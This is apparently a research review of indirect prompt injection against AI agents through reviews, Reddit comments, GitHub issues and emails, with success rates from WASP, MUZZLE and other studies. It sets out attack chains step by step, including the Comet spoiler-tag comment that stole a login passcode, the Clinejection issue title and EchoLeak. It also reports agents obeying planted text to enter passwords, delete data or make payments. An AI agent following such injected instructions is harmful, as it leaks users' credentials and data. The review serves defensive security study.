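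When one agent visits one page, the three attackers can be roughly ranked by strength, with the account holder weakest, the site owner next and the man in the middle strongest. The owner can post any review that a customer could, put it first and delete the replies. Someone who controls the connection can change whatever the owner could change on that page, and can do the same on other sites, but does not get the shop's customer database. A relay between the agent and the model has even more control over that agent, since it can alter everything the model receives and returns.

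The ranking does not hold for the number of agents each attacker can reach, because the owner of an unknown site lacks the audience that a poster gets from a popular one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two real campaigns that the security company Zscaler investigated. In both, the attackers first had to manipulate search results so that agents would find their sites. One site was disguised as documentation for a programming library and contained instructions for agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

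The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models judged it legitimate, but neither did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison. An attacker who posts a review on a well-known marketplace does not risk being exposed this way, because the marketplace is real.

An attack that rarely works can mislead more agents than a reliable one if it reaches far more of them. In an invented example, 100 agents a day visit an unknown shop whose attack works 97% of the time, and 20,000 agents a day read a popular product page where a planted review works 1% of the time. The shop misleads 97 agents a day and the reviewer misleads 200.

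Hostile site owners mostly seem to have small audiences. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that injected instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most common on those ranked between 100,000 and 1 million, although job, shopping and web-hosting sites had raised rates even near the top. A relay can reach only its own customers, but it can interfere with everything their agents do, so it is a small risk for most people and a very serious one for anyone who picks a hostile relay.

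An attacker may not need to control the page either. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controlled only the text attached to its own product, roughly as a marketplace seller does. It knew nothing about the user and could not change the product's public facts. In the text, it gave the agent general instructions to favour the product, relate it to the user's needs and offer help with it. The agent had legitimate access to the user's notes or history, so it could supply the personal details itself. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users explicitly chose the product an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points more often than with neutral text in three test environments.

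The users in this experiment were language models choosing among only three products at a time, so the effect could be much smaller in a real marketplace. But an attacker has little need for a false button if they can get a recommendation onto the user's screen with reasons drawn from the user's own notes.

### Why owner experiments overstate a poster's power

A reviewer could not carry out the WebInject attack, because it depends on code running in the page, yet reports on agent security often quote its success rate alongside results for comments and reviews. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) similarly notes that WebInject assumes access to the model's internals and control of the entire displayed page. That paper's own attack, WebMirage, alters one piece of content so that the agent keeps choosing it even when its position on the page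 and the items around it change. This is closer to the situation of a seller, who can upload a product photo but cannot choose which rival products appear beside it.

Experiments that give the attacker a site owner's powers also tend to skip the question of whether the agent will see the attack. The agent starts on the attacker's page with the hostile element already in view. A malicious review on a real site may be on the fourth page of reviews, or the platform may have deleted it. An attack that works 90% of the time once the agent sees it will work 9% of the time if the agent sees it on one visit in ten.

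A poster can still have a higher success rate than a site owner when the attacks and models differ. The pop-ups in the WebInject experiments used an owner's powers but mostly failed, while Wang, Wang and colleagues got large effects from product text alone.

Someone who can only post content can use an attack only if it still works when submitted through the site's own posting form. WebInject would not work that way, and neither would a page that only agents see. Natalie Carter's inflated résumé would, but the recruiter could read it too.

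## How a post comes to be read by an agent

A planted review can affect an agent only after exposure, which means that the attacker's text has entered the agent's context. Some studies of search agents assume exposure, as the site-owner experiments described earlier do. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker gets a page into the results of every relevant search. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions: a search has to retrieve the text, and then the model has to use it.

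Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured both steps. They tested deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. No report mentioned the attacker's product unless the agent had retrieved the altered page, so the chance of a mention splits into two factors:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention | exposure)

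The second factor is the chance of a mention once the search has returned the planted text. For a system called Co-STORM, the search returned the text in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of those runs led to a mention. Overall, 30.7% of reports contained a mention.

The 38–51% range mentioned earlier comes from this study. Its abstract describes the range as the share of reports that cite the planted text, and *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats that description. In the detailed results, however, the range is the share of exposed runs whose reports mentioned the product. Across all runs, the share was 22–37%.

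### The same pages keep turning up

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker need not know the user's exact question or the agent's searches if related questions keep leading to the same pages. They define the recurrence of a page u, for an agent A and a set of related questions Q, as

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

Here R_A(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question q, the bracket equals 1 if u is in that set and 0 if not, and the sum runs over every question in Q. A thread that the agent retrieves for 8 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.73. Recurrence measures only how often the agent retrieves a page, and the agent can still ignore a page it has retrieved.

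The researchers tested three open-source systems on 176 questions across 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and cancelling Xfinity internet. STORM researches a question from several perspectives, Co-STORM has several agents discuss it, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics. All three used the same Google search service and the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

Co-STORM retrieved 16.7% of its pages from user-generated content (UGC) sites, STORM 18.7% and OmniThink 23.4%. More than half of those UGC pages were on Reddit. UGC sites made up a similar share of cited pages, at 17–19%. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a UGC page that appeared for two or more questions. STORM had 163 such pages, 48 of them for questions about Xfinity. No system had more than one such page for questions about weight-loss supplements.

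These topics are narrower than they sound. The 176 questions are 16 originals plus ten rewordings of each by GPT-5.1, and they came from a larger set chosen partly because UGC seemed likely to come up. The results are therefore good evidence that rewording a question doesn't protect the user, but weaker evidence that one comment can reach everyone interested in a subject.

High recurrence in one batch of runs also doesn't guarantee exposure in the next. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. Yet the attack results list no exposed OmniThink runs for that topic, and the paper doesn't explain why.

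### Thirteen added words

Zhang and colleagues put software between the agent and the search service instead of posting anything on the live web. When a chosen page came up, the software added text promoting an invented business or product.

In the main test, the software added about 13 words to the page's snippet, the extract of roughly 25 words that a search engine shows under a link. Reddit blocks simple requests for its pages, so these agents normally saw only a thread's snippet. In a second test, the researchers fetched full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of each.

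Each cell below multiplies exposure by the mention rate among exposed runs. (Small mismatches come from rounding.)

| Test | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet, one page altered | 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7% | 76.2% × 48.6% = 37.1% | 57.4% × 37.8% = 21.7% |
| Snippet, three pages altered | 66.1% × 61.9% = 40.9% | 87.5% × 52.4% = 45.8% | 78.7% × 41.7% = 32.8% |
| Full thread, three pages altered | 35.7% × 52.5% = 18.8% | 75.6% × 40.6% = 30.7% | 61.7% × 29.7% = 18.3% |

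The systems' results differ because they handle retrieved text differently. Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its notes, so it cited the altered page in every exposed run. OmniThink passes on only the three passages most similar to each section of the report, which removed some of the planted text. More exposure did not always help the attacker. When the researchers altered every thread that came up from one Reddit community, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but only 20.0% of its reports mentioned the product.

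With three altered pages in both tests, the mention rate among exposed runs was 9–12 percentage points lower for full threads than for snippets, and the overall rate was 14–22 points lower, although the planted text was ten times as long. That is still a lot of influence for text that made up less than 4% of what the agent retrieved. The researchers describe the full-thread results as comparable to the snippet results or modestly lower, but they compare three altered threads with one altered snippet.

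The snippet test also favors the attacker, because a real commenter can't control which words of a page appear in a search engine's snippet. A new comment at the bottom of a long thread may never appear there. The full-thread test avoids this problem and puts the text at the end of the thread, the worst position for the attacker. Co-STORM keeps only 1,000 words of retrieved text per turn of its discussion, and STORM keeps 4,000, so either may cut off the end of a thread before the model sees it. The researchers count a run as exposed once the search returns the text, even if the system later discards it. The full-thread rates of 18–31% are probably the better guide to what a comment could do to an agent that reads whole pages.

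Both tests give the attacker good information. The researchers chose which pages to alter by looking at what each system had already retrieved for the same questions, while a real attacker would have to guess from their own searches. The model that wrote the planted text also saw 80% of the questions. This probably helped, because a short snippet is especially convincing to a model when it closely resembles the query, as Triedman explains in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

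Length and subject affected the second factor, how often exposed runs produced a mention. On the Xfinity questions, text of about 8 words produced a mention in 15–43% of exposed runs, depending on the system. Text of about 21 words produced one in all of Co-STORM's exposed runs, 89% of STORM's and half of OmniThink's. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of exposed reports, compared with 0–30% for an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more likely to treat an unknown coin as dubious.

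After a Reddit community about supplements reported similar manipulation and changed its rules, Zhang and colleagues ran 460 more questions, adapted from real posts about compounds with little evidence behind them. They tried to get Co-STORM with snippets to recommend a compound that does not exist. The search returned the planted text in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the compound. When the search did return the planted text, 46.5% of reports mentioned the compound, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The attack did much worse overall almost entirely because the search returned the planted text about two-thirds less often once the questions came from many different people instead of from a model rewording the same few.

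### Three attempted defences

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence at each of three stages: choosing sources, screening what comes back, and checking the finished report.

To test the first defence, the researchers made Co-STORM ignore eight sites that host user-generated content (UGC), including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This rules out attacks through those sites, but not through other places where anyone can post. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and a grading model's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers conclude that blocking UGC degrades the reports, but the drop in score is tiny. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses the loss of first-hand experience. That seems plausible for restaurant tips, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it. On these figures, blocking looks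 like a better defence than they suggest, at least for questions that other sources can answer.

Screening by fluency failed more clearly. Some earlier attacks on search-based systems used strings of odd words, which a filter can catch because a language model assigns them low probability. The planted sentences here were slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, so such a filter would remove honest users' posts and keep the advertisement. Removing the most fluent text instead would not help much. The researchers compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 clean ones, and by the best of three measures, a random poisoned snippet was more fluent than a random clean one 67.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

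They also calculated that having a model judge each snippet of user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of model calls. They did not report how many poisoned snippets this would catch.

Finally, they compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found that manipulation did not make the two unusually different. These pairs scored 0.86–0.89 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.72–0.80. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a fairer baseline, since reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Even so, a measure of overall similarity is unlikely to detect one added name in a long report. Checking whether each recommended business exists would have caught the invented names in these tests, but it would not catch an attacker promoting a real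 product.

### Exposure in commercial products

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the poisoned reports. A current model might be more skeptical of a lone recommendation, which would lower the second factor. It might also run different searches, which would change the first factor.

For commercial systems, Zhang and colleagues could observe only citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). One YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity appeared in Gemini's answers to 19 questions. OpenAI's low figure is only partly reassuring, because an agent can be influenced by a page it reads but doesn't cite.

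The share also depends on the subject. Mochizuki and colleagues found that when GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered political questions, about 30% of their citations went to sources that require at most registration to publish. The answers reflected those sources less closely than others, so the sources' share of citations may overstate their influence.

None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues came closer. They used ordinary accounts to publish harmless articles on sites that 10 AI search products already cited often, then checked whether the products picked them up. Within a week, eight of the ten cited an article about an invented concept. Across three subjects, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers collected that week cited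 one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated a distinctive phrase or number from them.

A page about a concept that nobody else has written about has no competition, so getting an agent to read it is unusually easy. When the articles took a side in an existing debate, only three of the ten products ever cited them or repeated their phrases.

Liu and colleagues ran five matched comparisons, and each time the article on a frequently cited site appeared in answers first. The best result on a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week. This suggests that an account on a popular site can be more useful to an attacker than their own website.

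### Rewritten searches and changing results

Commercial products seem to return less predictable sets of pages than the three open systems did. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, asked ChatGPT the same 80 questions 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 in its faster "Instant" mode, ChatGPT retrieved about 132 different pages per question across the 20 runs. Of these, 44.5% came up in only one run, and 7.7%, or roughly ten pages, came up in at least 14.

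An attacker would want one of those ten pages to be open to comments. ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words in these runs, so an attacker who types the likely question into a search engine may not find the same pages. The runs overlapped more in websites than in individual pages, which favours an attacker who posts in many threads on one site.

Retrieval also matters more than how a page is written. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed 651 questions about home internet for 90 days, using small models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Among pages on the same website, differences in retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while page properties such as length and how well the page matched the questions explained 2.8%. Reddit received 13% of Gemini's citations,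 but 64% of ChatGPT's went to internet providers' websites, where ordinary commenters usually can't post.

An attacker's list of good targets also goes out of date. Comparing two-week periods, Chen and Koudas found that 40% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations persisted two weeks later, but only 14% did after ten weeks. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports that sources cited on both of two consecutive days made up 34–42% of those cited on either day. If the two lists are equally long, somewhat more than half of each day's sources returned the next day.

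A post that reaches one product may not reach another. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on ten prompts, and two products had no page in common in 86.7% of the comparisons. The open systems that Zhang and colleagues tested overlapped more, but they shared a search service.

### Delays before and after

A post must also stay up until a search service has indexed it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the first citation came between one day and more than five days after publication. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to place posts about an invented research technique, and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, cited one of them within an hour. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist whose invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters appeared in Google's AI answers in under 24 hours, though that page was on the journalist's own website.

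Agents can also remain exposed to a post after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the invented concept when measurements ended on day 15. Removing a comment may therefore protect people who read the site sooner than people who use agents. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments would survive moderation, so their exposure rates apply only while the comments are still up and in the search results.

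### Document searches and pages opened directly

Agents that search a collection of documents, such as a mailbox or a company's files, often retrieve whatever is closest in meaning to the question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions in 11 standard collections. Ordinary questions never retrieved them, because genuine documents matched better. When the planted text began with a few words tuned to an expected question, it nearly always came up. The first result suggests that many careless attacks would fail unnoticed, but this is little protection against an attacker who can guess the question and has access to the model that does the matching.

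An attacker can avoid competing for search rankings by messaging a user directly or by posting on a page that the user asks the agent to read. If someone opens a product page for headphones and asks whether they are any good, the agent will read at least some of the reviews. The user need not scroll down to a hostile review for the agent to read it, since the browser agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested also read off-screen text.

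The agent reads that review only if the site loads it and the program around the model doesn't cut it off. On a product with 5,000 reviews, the site's sorting order may determine which dozen the agent reads. A reviewer could then make the agent more likely to read their review by collecting "helpful" votes from other accounts.

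## Instructions planted in comments, posts and issues

At worst, a hostile comment can make an agent do something its user never asked for, which is called control-flow hijacking. In the summer of 2025, a Reddit comment was enough to hijack the agent built into Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity.

### A Reddit comment that could take over an account

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, described the attack in August 2025. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Their demonstration went like this:

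1. The attacker comments on a Reddit post and puts instructions behind a spoiler tag, Reddit's own formatting for covering text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A user opens the post and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page.
3. The agent reads the covered text with everything else and starts to follow it. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies their email address.
4. It opens Perplexity's login page at an address with an extra dot after the domain name. The browser treats this as a different site, where the user is not logged in, so the agent can ask Perplexity to email a one-time passcode.
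5. It opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the passcode.
6. It replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the passcode.

The attacker can now log in to Perplexity as the user, who did nothing after clicking the summary button.

Browsers normally stop code on one site from reading another, but that rule doesn't apply here because the agent moved between sites as the user could have. The attacker didn't need a server to collect the passcode, since the agent posted it in a Reddit reply. The attacker would probably have to watch the thread, because such codes usually expire quickly.

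Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July, two days after Brave reported the flaw, but a retest the next day showed the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. After publishing their account on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet was still not fully protected and reported the problem again. They don't describe what Perplexity changed, so it is unclear whether the fixes addressed the general weakness or only this version of the attack.

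They trace the weakness to Comet passing page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. They also question whether a browser needs access to someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. Their post shows that the attack was possible on a real product, but a single demonstration can't show how often it would work.

### Agents that start to obey but don't finish

Evtimov and colleagues measured such attacks with WASP, a benchmark released in April 2025 in which the attacker can only write posts, issues and comments on copies of Reddit and GitLab. The attacker had 21 goals. Twelve were on GitLab, such as deleting the user's project or making the attacker one of its owners. Nine were on Reddit, such as changing the email address on the user's account or sending someone a phishing message. The users' own tasks were easy, such as upvoting a post or commenting on an issue.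 Each goal was paired with two user tasks and two ways of writing the instruction, which gave 84 tests.

They measured success in two ways. They used a model to judge, from the agent's reasoning and actions, whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task, and they checked the site automatically to see whether the attacker's goal had been reached. Every test began with the agent on the page that contained the attack, so exposure was certain.

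Depending on the model and its setup, agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16–86% of tests but completed the attack in only 0–17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates, even though OpenAI had trained it to give text from web pages the lowest authority. It began to follow the instructions in 72 of 84 tests and completed the attack in 14. Claude Sonnet 3.7 began to follow them in 45 tests and completed the attack in three.

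Evtimov and colleagues hand-labelled the actions of a GPT-4o agent to find out why so many attacks stalled. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action served the attacker. It sometimes then returned to the user's task, but often it got confused and clicked on something irrelevant, even while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. They call this "security through incompetence". The agents also completed only 2–21% of a harder set of harmless tasks on the same two sites.

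Most of these tests let the attacker know what the user had asked for. When the attacker did not know, diversions of Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell from 50% to 32% and completed attacks from 3.6% to zero. (In this comparison the agent's instructions also warned it not to obey web pages.)

If incompetence was the main protection, attacks should succeed more often as agents improve, unless the agents also learn to resist.

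### Better attacks, then more resistant agents

The WASP attacks were simple texts written by hand, and Evtimov and colleagues called for stronger ones. In February 2026, *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues) introduced a program that finds such attacks automatically. It first runs the agent on a normal task and records what it reads. It then ranks the places in that record where an ordinary user could write, puts a placeholder in the best one, and checks where the placeholder appears in the model's input. Next, it drafts an instruction and rewords it until the model abandons its task. Finally, it runs the full attack and, if that fails, tries different wording or a different place.

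An attacker would need their own copy of the agent to do this research. They could then carry out the attack with only an ordinary account, although some of the attacks also use a website the attacker controls. The program wrote its final text directly into each site's database, so the tests don't show whether a real site's posting form would have accepted it.

MUZZLE found 44 attacks that worked from start to finish on simulated websites, all confirmed by a person. Adding up the reported results gives 100 runs, of which 44 succeeded, though these were not 44 different kinds of attack. The program could try several times within a run, so 44% is the success rate for an attacker who can keep trying, and a single attempt would succeed less often.

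On all three sites where the attacks began, comments and replies worked better than new posts, issues or listings. On the forum, new posts sank down the busy feed before the agent saw them, but a commenter can choose a thread that the agent is likely to open.

The most reliable attack posted on the forum was a reply that sent GPT-4o to a fake login page, presented as a verification step needed to finish the user's task. The agent entered the user's username and password in four of five runs, although it tended not to give out a password when asked directly. In another attack, a reply on a classified-ads site led the agent to log in to a separate database tool with stored credentials and delete a table of orders. This worked in two of five runs.

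In October 2026, Seip and colleagues tested newer models on 42 tasks adapted from WASP. They varied how many steps each attack required, so that an agent would not seem secure just because the attack was too much work. The easiest attack needed only a click on a link.

| Test | Model | Began to obey | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues, April 2025, 84 tests each | GPT-4o | 43% | 4% |
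| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 4% |
| | o1 | 86% | 17% |
| Syros and colleagues, February 2026, forum only, 15 runs each | GPT-4o | 80% | 47% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 67% | 67% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 60% |
| Seip and colleagues, October 2026, 42 tasks each | Qwen3.8-27B | Not measured | 5% (in any of three attempts) |
| | GPT-5.6-Luna | Not measured | 7% |

In the 2026 forum tests, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 finished every attack they began, so they no longer showed the gap between starting and finishing attacks that Evtimov and colleagues had found. GPT-4o finished far more attacks than it had in 2025. The model was the same, but the goals and the software around it were different, and the attacks were stronger. Syros and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack text on goals that MUZZLE had already achieved. MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 87% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed wording. Choosing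 those goals favoured MUZZLE, but the difference is large enough to suggest that weak attacks partly explain the low rates in 2025.

The software around the model also affected how often attacks succeeded. Agent-E has one part that plans and another that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect that the browsing part has been hijacked. On a code-hosting site, Agent-E finished seven of the nine attacks it began, while the simpler Browser Use finished three of 11. Neither agent had any defence designed against injected instructions.

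The same two agents completed 82% and 98% of the users' own tasks while under attack, so incompetence can't explain the low rates in October 2026. The agents seem to have resisted the attacks. But WASP's wording had been public for 18 months by then, so the models may have learned to recognise that style of attack without becoming much harder to mislead in other ways.

In two of the 42 tasks, one on Reddit and one on GitLab, the attacker was a stranger commenting on someone else's post or issue, which Seip and colleagues consider the weakest position for an attacker. Each task hid the hostile comment in a harmless discussion. Two cases are too few to give a useful success rate. MUZZLE provides better evidence about comments. There, a comment was usually the attacker's best option, but only after the program had learned which pages the agent would open.

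### Instructions worded as help

Attackers can make an instruction look like useful advice about the user's task, which *Mind the Web* calls a task-aligned injection. For example, a comment might claim that the page is out of date and that a better version is elsewhere, rather than telling the agent to ignore its orders. Because pages do move, a competent assistant has good reason to follow such a notice.

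The researchers built a travel website where visitors could leave comments, posted hostile comments there, and asked agents to summarise or analyse the page. One comment promised a more complete summary to anyone who joined a video meeting. The agent Do Browser, which runs as an extension in the user's own browser, joined with the camera and microphone on. Another comment got the agent Browser Use to open a system file on the user's computer and send its contents to the attacker.

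In further tests of Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each attack succeeded in 80–100% of 20 trials on each model. The researchers sometimes reworded the more complex attacks to suit a particular model, so some of these rates reflect that tuning. The models are also old now.

*Mind the Web* also reports that OpenAI's Operator raised fewer warnings when a comment was worded as a recommendation than when it was worded as an order, but gives no figures. Seip and colleagues provide better evidence from newer models. In 65 of their tasks, the user asked the agent to find out how to do something, such as install a program, and then do it. In the post, file or chat message with the answer, the attacker claimed that a harmful action had to come first. With three attempts per task, these attacks succeeded at least once in 46% of tasks against Qwen3.8-27B and in 38% against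 GPT-5.6-Luna. Only 5% and 7% of the attacks adapted from WASP succeeded against the same agents.

This difference depends on the user's task as well as the attack's wording. WASP's attacks also presented the injected action as necessary for the task, but this was absurd because nobody has to delete a project to comment on it. In the newer tasks, the user had sent the agent to the page for instructions, so an extra step was much more plausible. The agents were most vulnerable when the user's request was vague. If the user only asks an agent to follow whatever the post recommends, the agent has little to compare an extra command with. Naming the exact package to install makes it easier for the agent to notice that another command doesn't belong.

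Stronger models did better on a small set of hard cases. Seip and colleagues chose ten tasks from their tests and ran them through Anthropic's computer-use service with its normal safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed every user task. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both using phishing emails rather than public posts. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent, which would matter for an agent that reads thousands of posts.

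### Issues that coding agents read

On GitHub, where programmers share code, anyone with an account can open an issue on most public projects. Many projects now have an agent that labels new issues, looks for duplicates or starts fixing the reported problem. The agent has to read what strangers write, and it may be able to run commands on a machine that holds the project's passwords.

In early 2026, the project behind Cline, a popular coding assistant, ran Claude Code whenever anyone opened an issue, let it run shell commands and write files, and put the issue's title in its prompt (Willison, 2026, *Clinejection*). A security researcher, Adnan Khan, showed that a title written to look like an error message could get the agent to install a package of the attacker's choice. Khan had tested this on a copy of the project, according to a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and published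 the finding on 9 February. Cline merged a fix about 30 minutes later.

Someone else may have found the flaw before Khan published it. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that by 31 January an account named "glthub-actions", which looks like the name of GitHub's automation service, had opened and closed a series of test issues on Cline's real project.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that on 17 February someone used a stolen publishing token to release a new version of Cline on npm, a public catalogue of software packages. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. By then the altered version had about 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Some of those downloads may have been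 automated or repeated, so fewer machines may have been affected.

LWN reports that an attacker stole the token by putting an instruction in an issue title. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also concludes that an unknown attacker exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. But Cline had removed the vulnerable agent on 9 February, so an issue title could not have triggered it on the 17th. If these accounts are right, the attacker probably took the token before the fix and used it later. Cline did not revoke the token until after the unauthorised release.

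The injected title was only the first step in the attack, which, according to Snyk, also depended on two weaknesses of a more familiar kind. One let attackers tamper with saved files that different automated jobs reuse, and the other was in how Cline handled its publishing credentials. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline has since stopped using long-lived tokens to publish its software.

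### How common such attacks are on GitHub

The best count comes from Nakibly and Babo's *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026). They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent may receive. Nearly all such text is in HTML comments, which the page doesn't display. They used models to narrow the results, removed text copied from projects' own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

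Of these, 2,281 contained hidden text meant for AI agents, but only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. Two-thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects had left for their own agents. The rest mostly restricted what agents could do or told them how to write.

The 43 attacks had three kinds of goal:

- Nineteen tried to steal passwords or other secrets. One issue, on Google's Gemini CLI project, looked like an ordinary bug report but told the project's agent to copy an access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might publish it.
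- Sixteen tried to get an agent to do the attacker a favour. Eleven of these came from one account, which posted them in its own projects and asked any agent that worked on them to give the account's projects stars.
- Eight tried to fake an agent's verdict. One, on a Microsoft project, claimed that someone had already reviewed the issue and told the agent to mark it as safe.

At least some of the attackers had researched their targets. Nine attacks named the target agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned from the project's public configuration files. Nineteen attacks targeted projects run by six large technology companies. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

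These figures understate the problem because the study counted only hidden text, which excludes instructions in plain view, like the issue titles in the Cline case. All the attacks were in issues or pull requests, but the data covered comments much less fully, so this is weak evidence that comments are safe.

Nakibly and Babo also tested the 43 attacks on five recent models, each playing the targeted agent with simulated tools. GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest and fastest, followed eight (19%), one of them only in part. The other four models followed none, although the two larger Claude models often returned no answer, which blocked the attack but also left the legitimate work undone. Each model gave only one response to each attack, so the test could miss attacks that need several steps. Still, the result is worrying for projects that run an agent on every new issue, because cost gives them a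 reason to choose a small, fast model.

Hostile issues also tend to stay online. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one of the targeted projects had deleted the issue. Some projects had closed theirs, but agents can still read closed issues.

Attackers could also forge the notes that projects leave for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden notes, in ten projects, recording that something was approved, was ready to merge or had skipped a check. Anyone who can comment can type the same words, and an agent that doesn't check who wrote them might believe them. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real notes, and did not test whether the agents check who wrote a note.

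### What the successful attacks had in common

The most damaging attacks used access the agent already had. Comet could read the user's Gmail because the user was logged in, MUZZLE's agents had stored passwords, and Cline's agent could run commands. *Mind the Web* lists what each of its nine kinds of attack needs. Reading private messages or posting in the user's name requires a logged-in session or stored credentials. Switching on the camera requires a site that already has the user's permission to use it, such as Google Meet. Four kinds need no special access: stopping the task, trapping the agent in a loop, sending it to another website and falsifying its answer. Keeping an agent logged out therefore prevents the worst results but not every attack.

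To steal something, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. Some of these attacks used a server or a fake login page, but any site where the agent can post may work too. Comet leaked the passcode on Reddit, the site the user had opened, so blocking unfamiliar websites would not have stopped the leak. Attacks that only delete or change something, such as those that remove a project, don't need a way to get data out.

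In the cases where an agent did serious damage, nobody had to approve the damaging step. OpenAI's Operator normally asked before posting anything, and *Mind the Web* found it much harder to make Operator post a comment as the user. It did post one after the user said they were going for coffee and asked it to handle the task "end-to-end". Operator also followed a link from a hostile comment to another website without asking, presumably because opening links is routine. A confirmation step helps only if the product classifies the action as risky and the user hasn't told the agent to carry on alone.

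An agent that sorts new issues usually has no person to consult, because it runs as soon as a stranger posts. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend giving it no secrets and only the permissions it needs, such as reading issues and adding labels. They also advise projects never to open a security gate based only on the agent's verdict, because whoever wrote the issue may have influenced that verdict.

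## Instructions sent in emails, invitations and shared documents

An attacker who sends an email chooses the victim and needs only an address, whereas the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet had no effect until a Comet user opened the right thread. An agent is also much more likely to read the attacker's text if it arrives by email. In one test in *LivePI* (2026), the user asks an agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, so anyone who sends a message shortly beforehand gets their text into the agent's context.

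Other readers can report a hostile comment, but a hostile email may have only one recipient, who may use an assistant to avoid reading it. The assistant can also access the private data that an attacker wants. Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An assistant connected to an inbox has the first two by design.

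### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee, from any address. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

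1. The attacker writes instructions that seem to be for the employee. The email never mentions AI, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, such as the rules on leave. Copilot's search returns part of the email along with internal documents.
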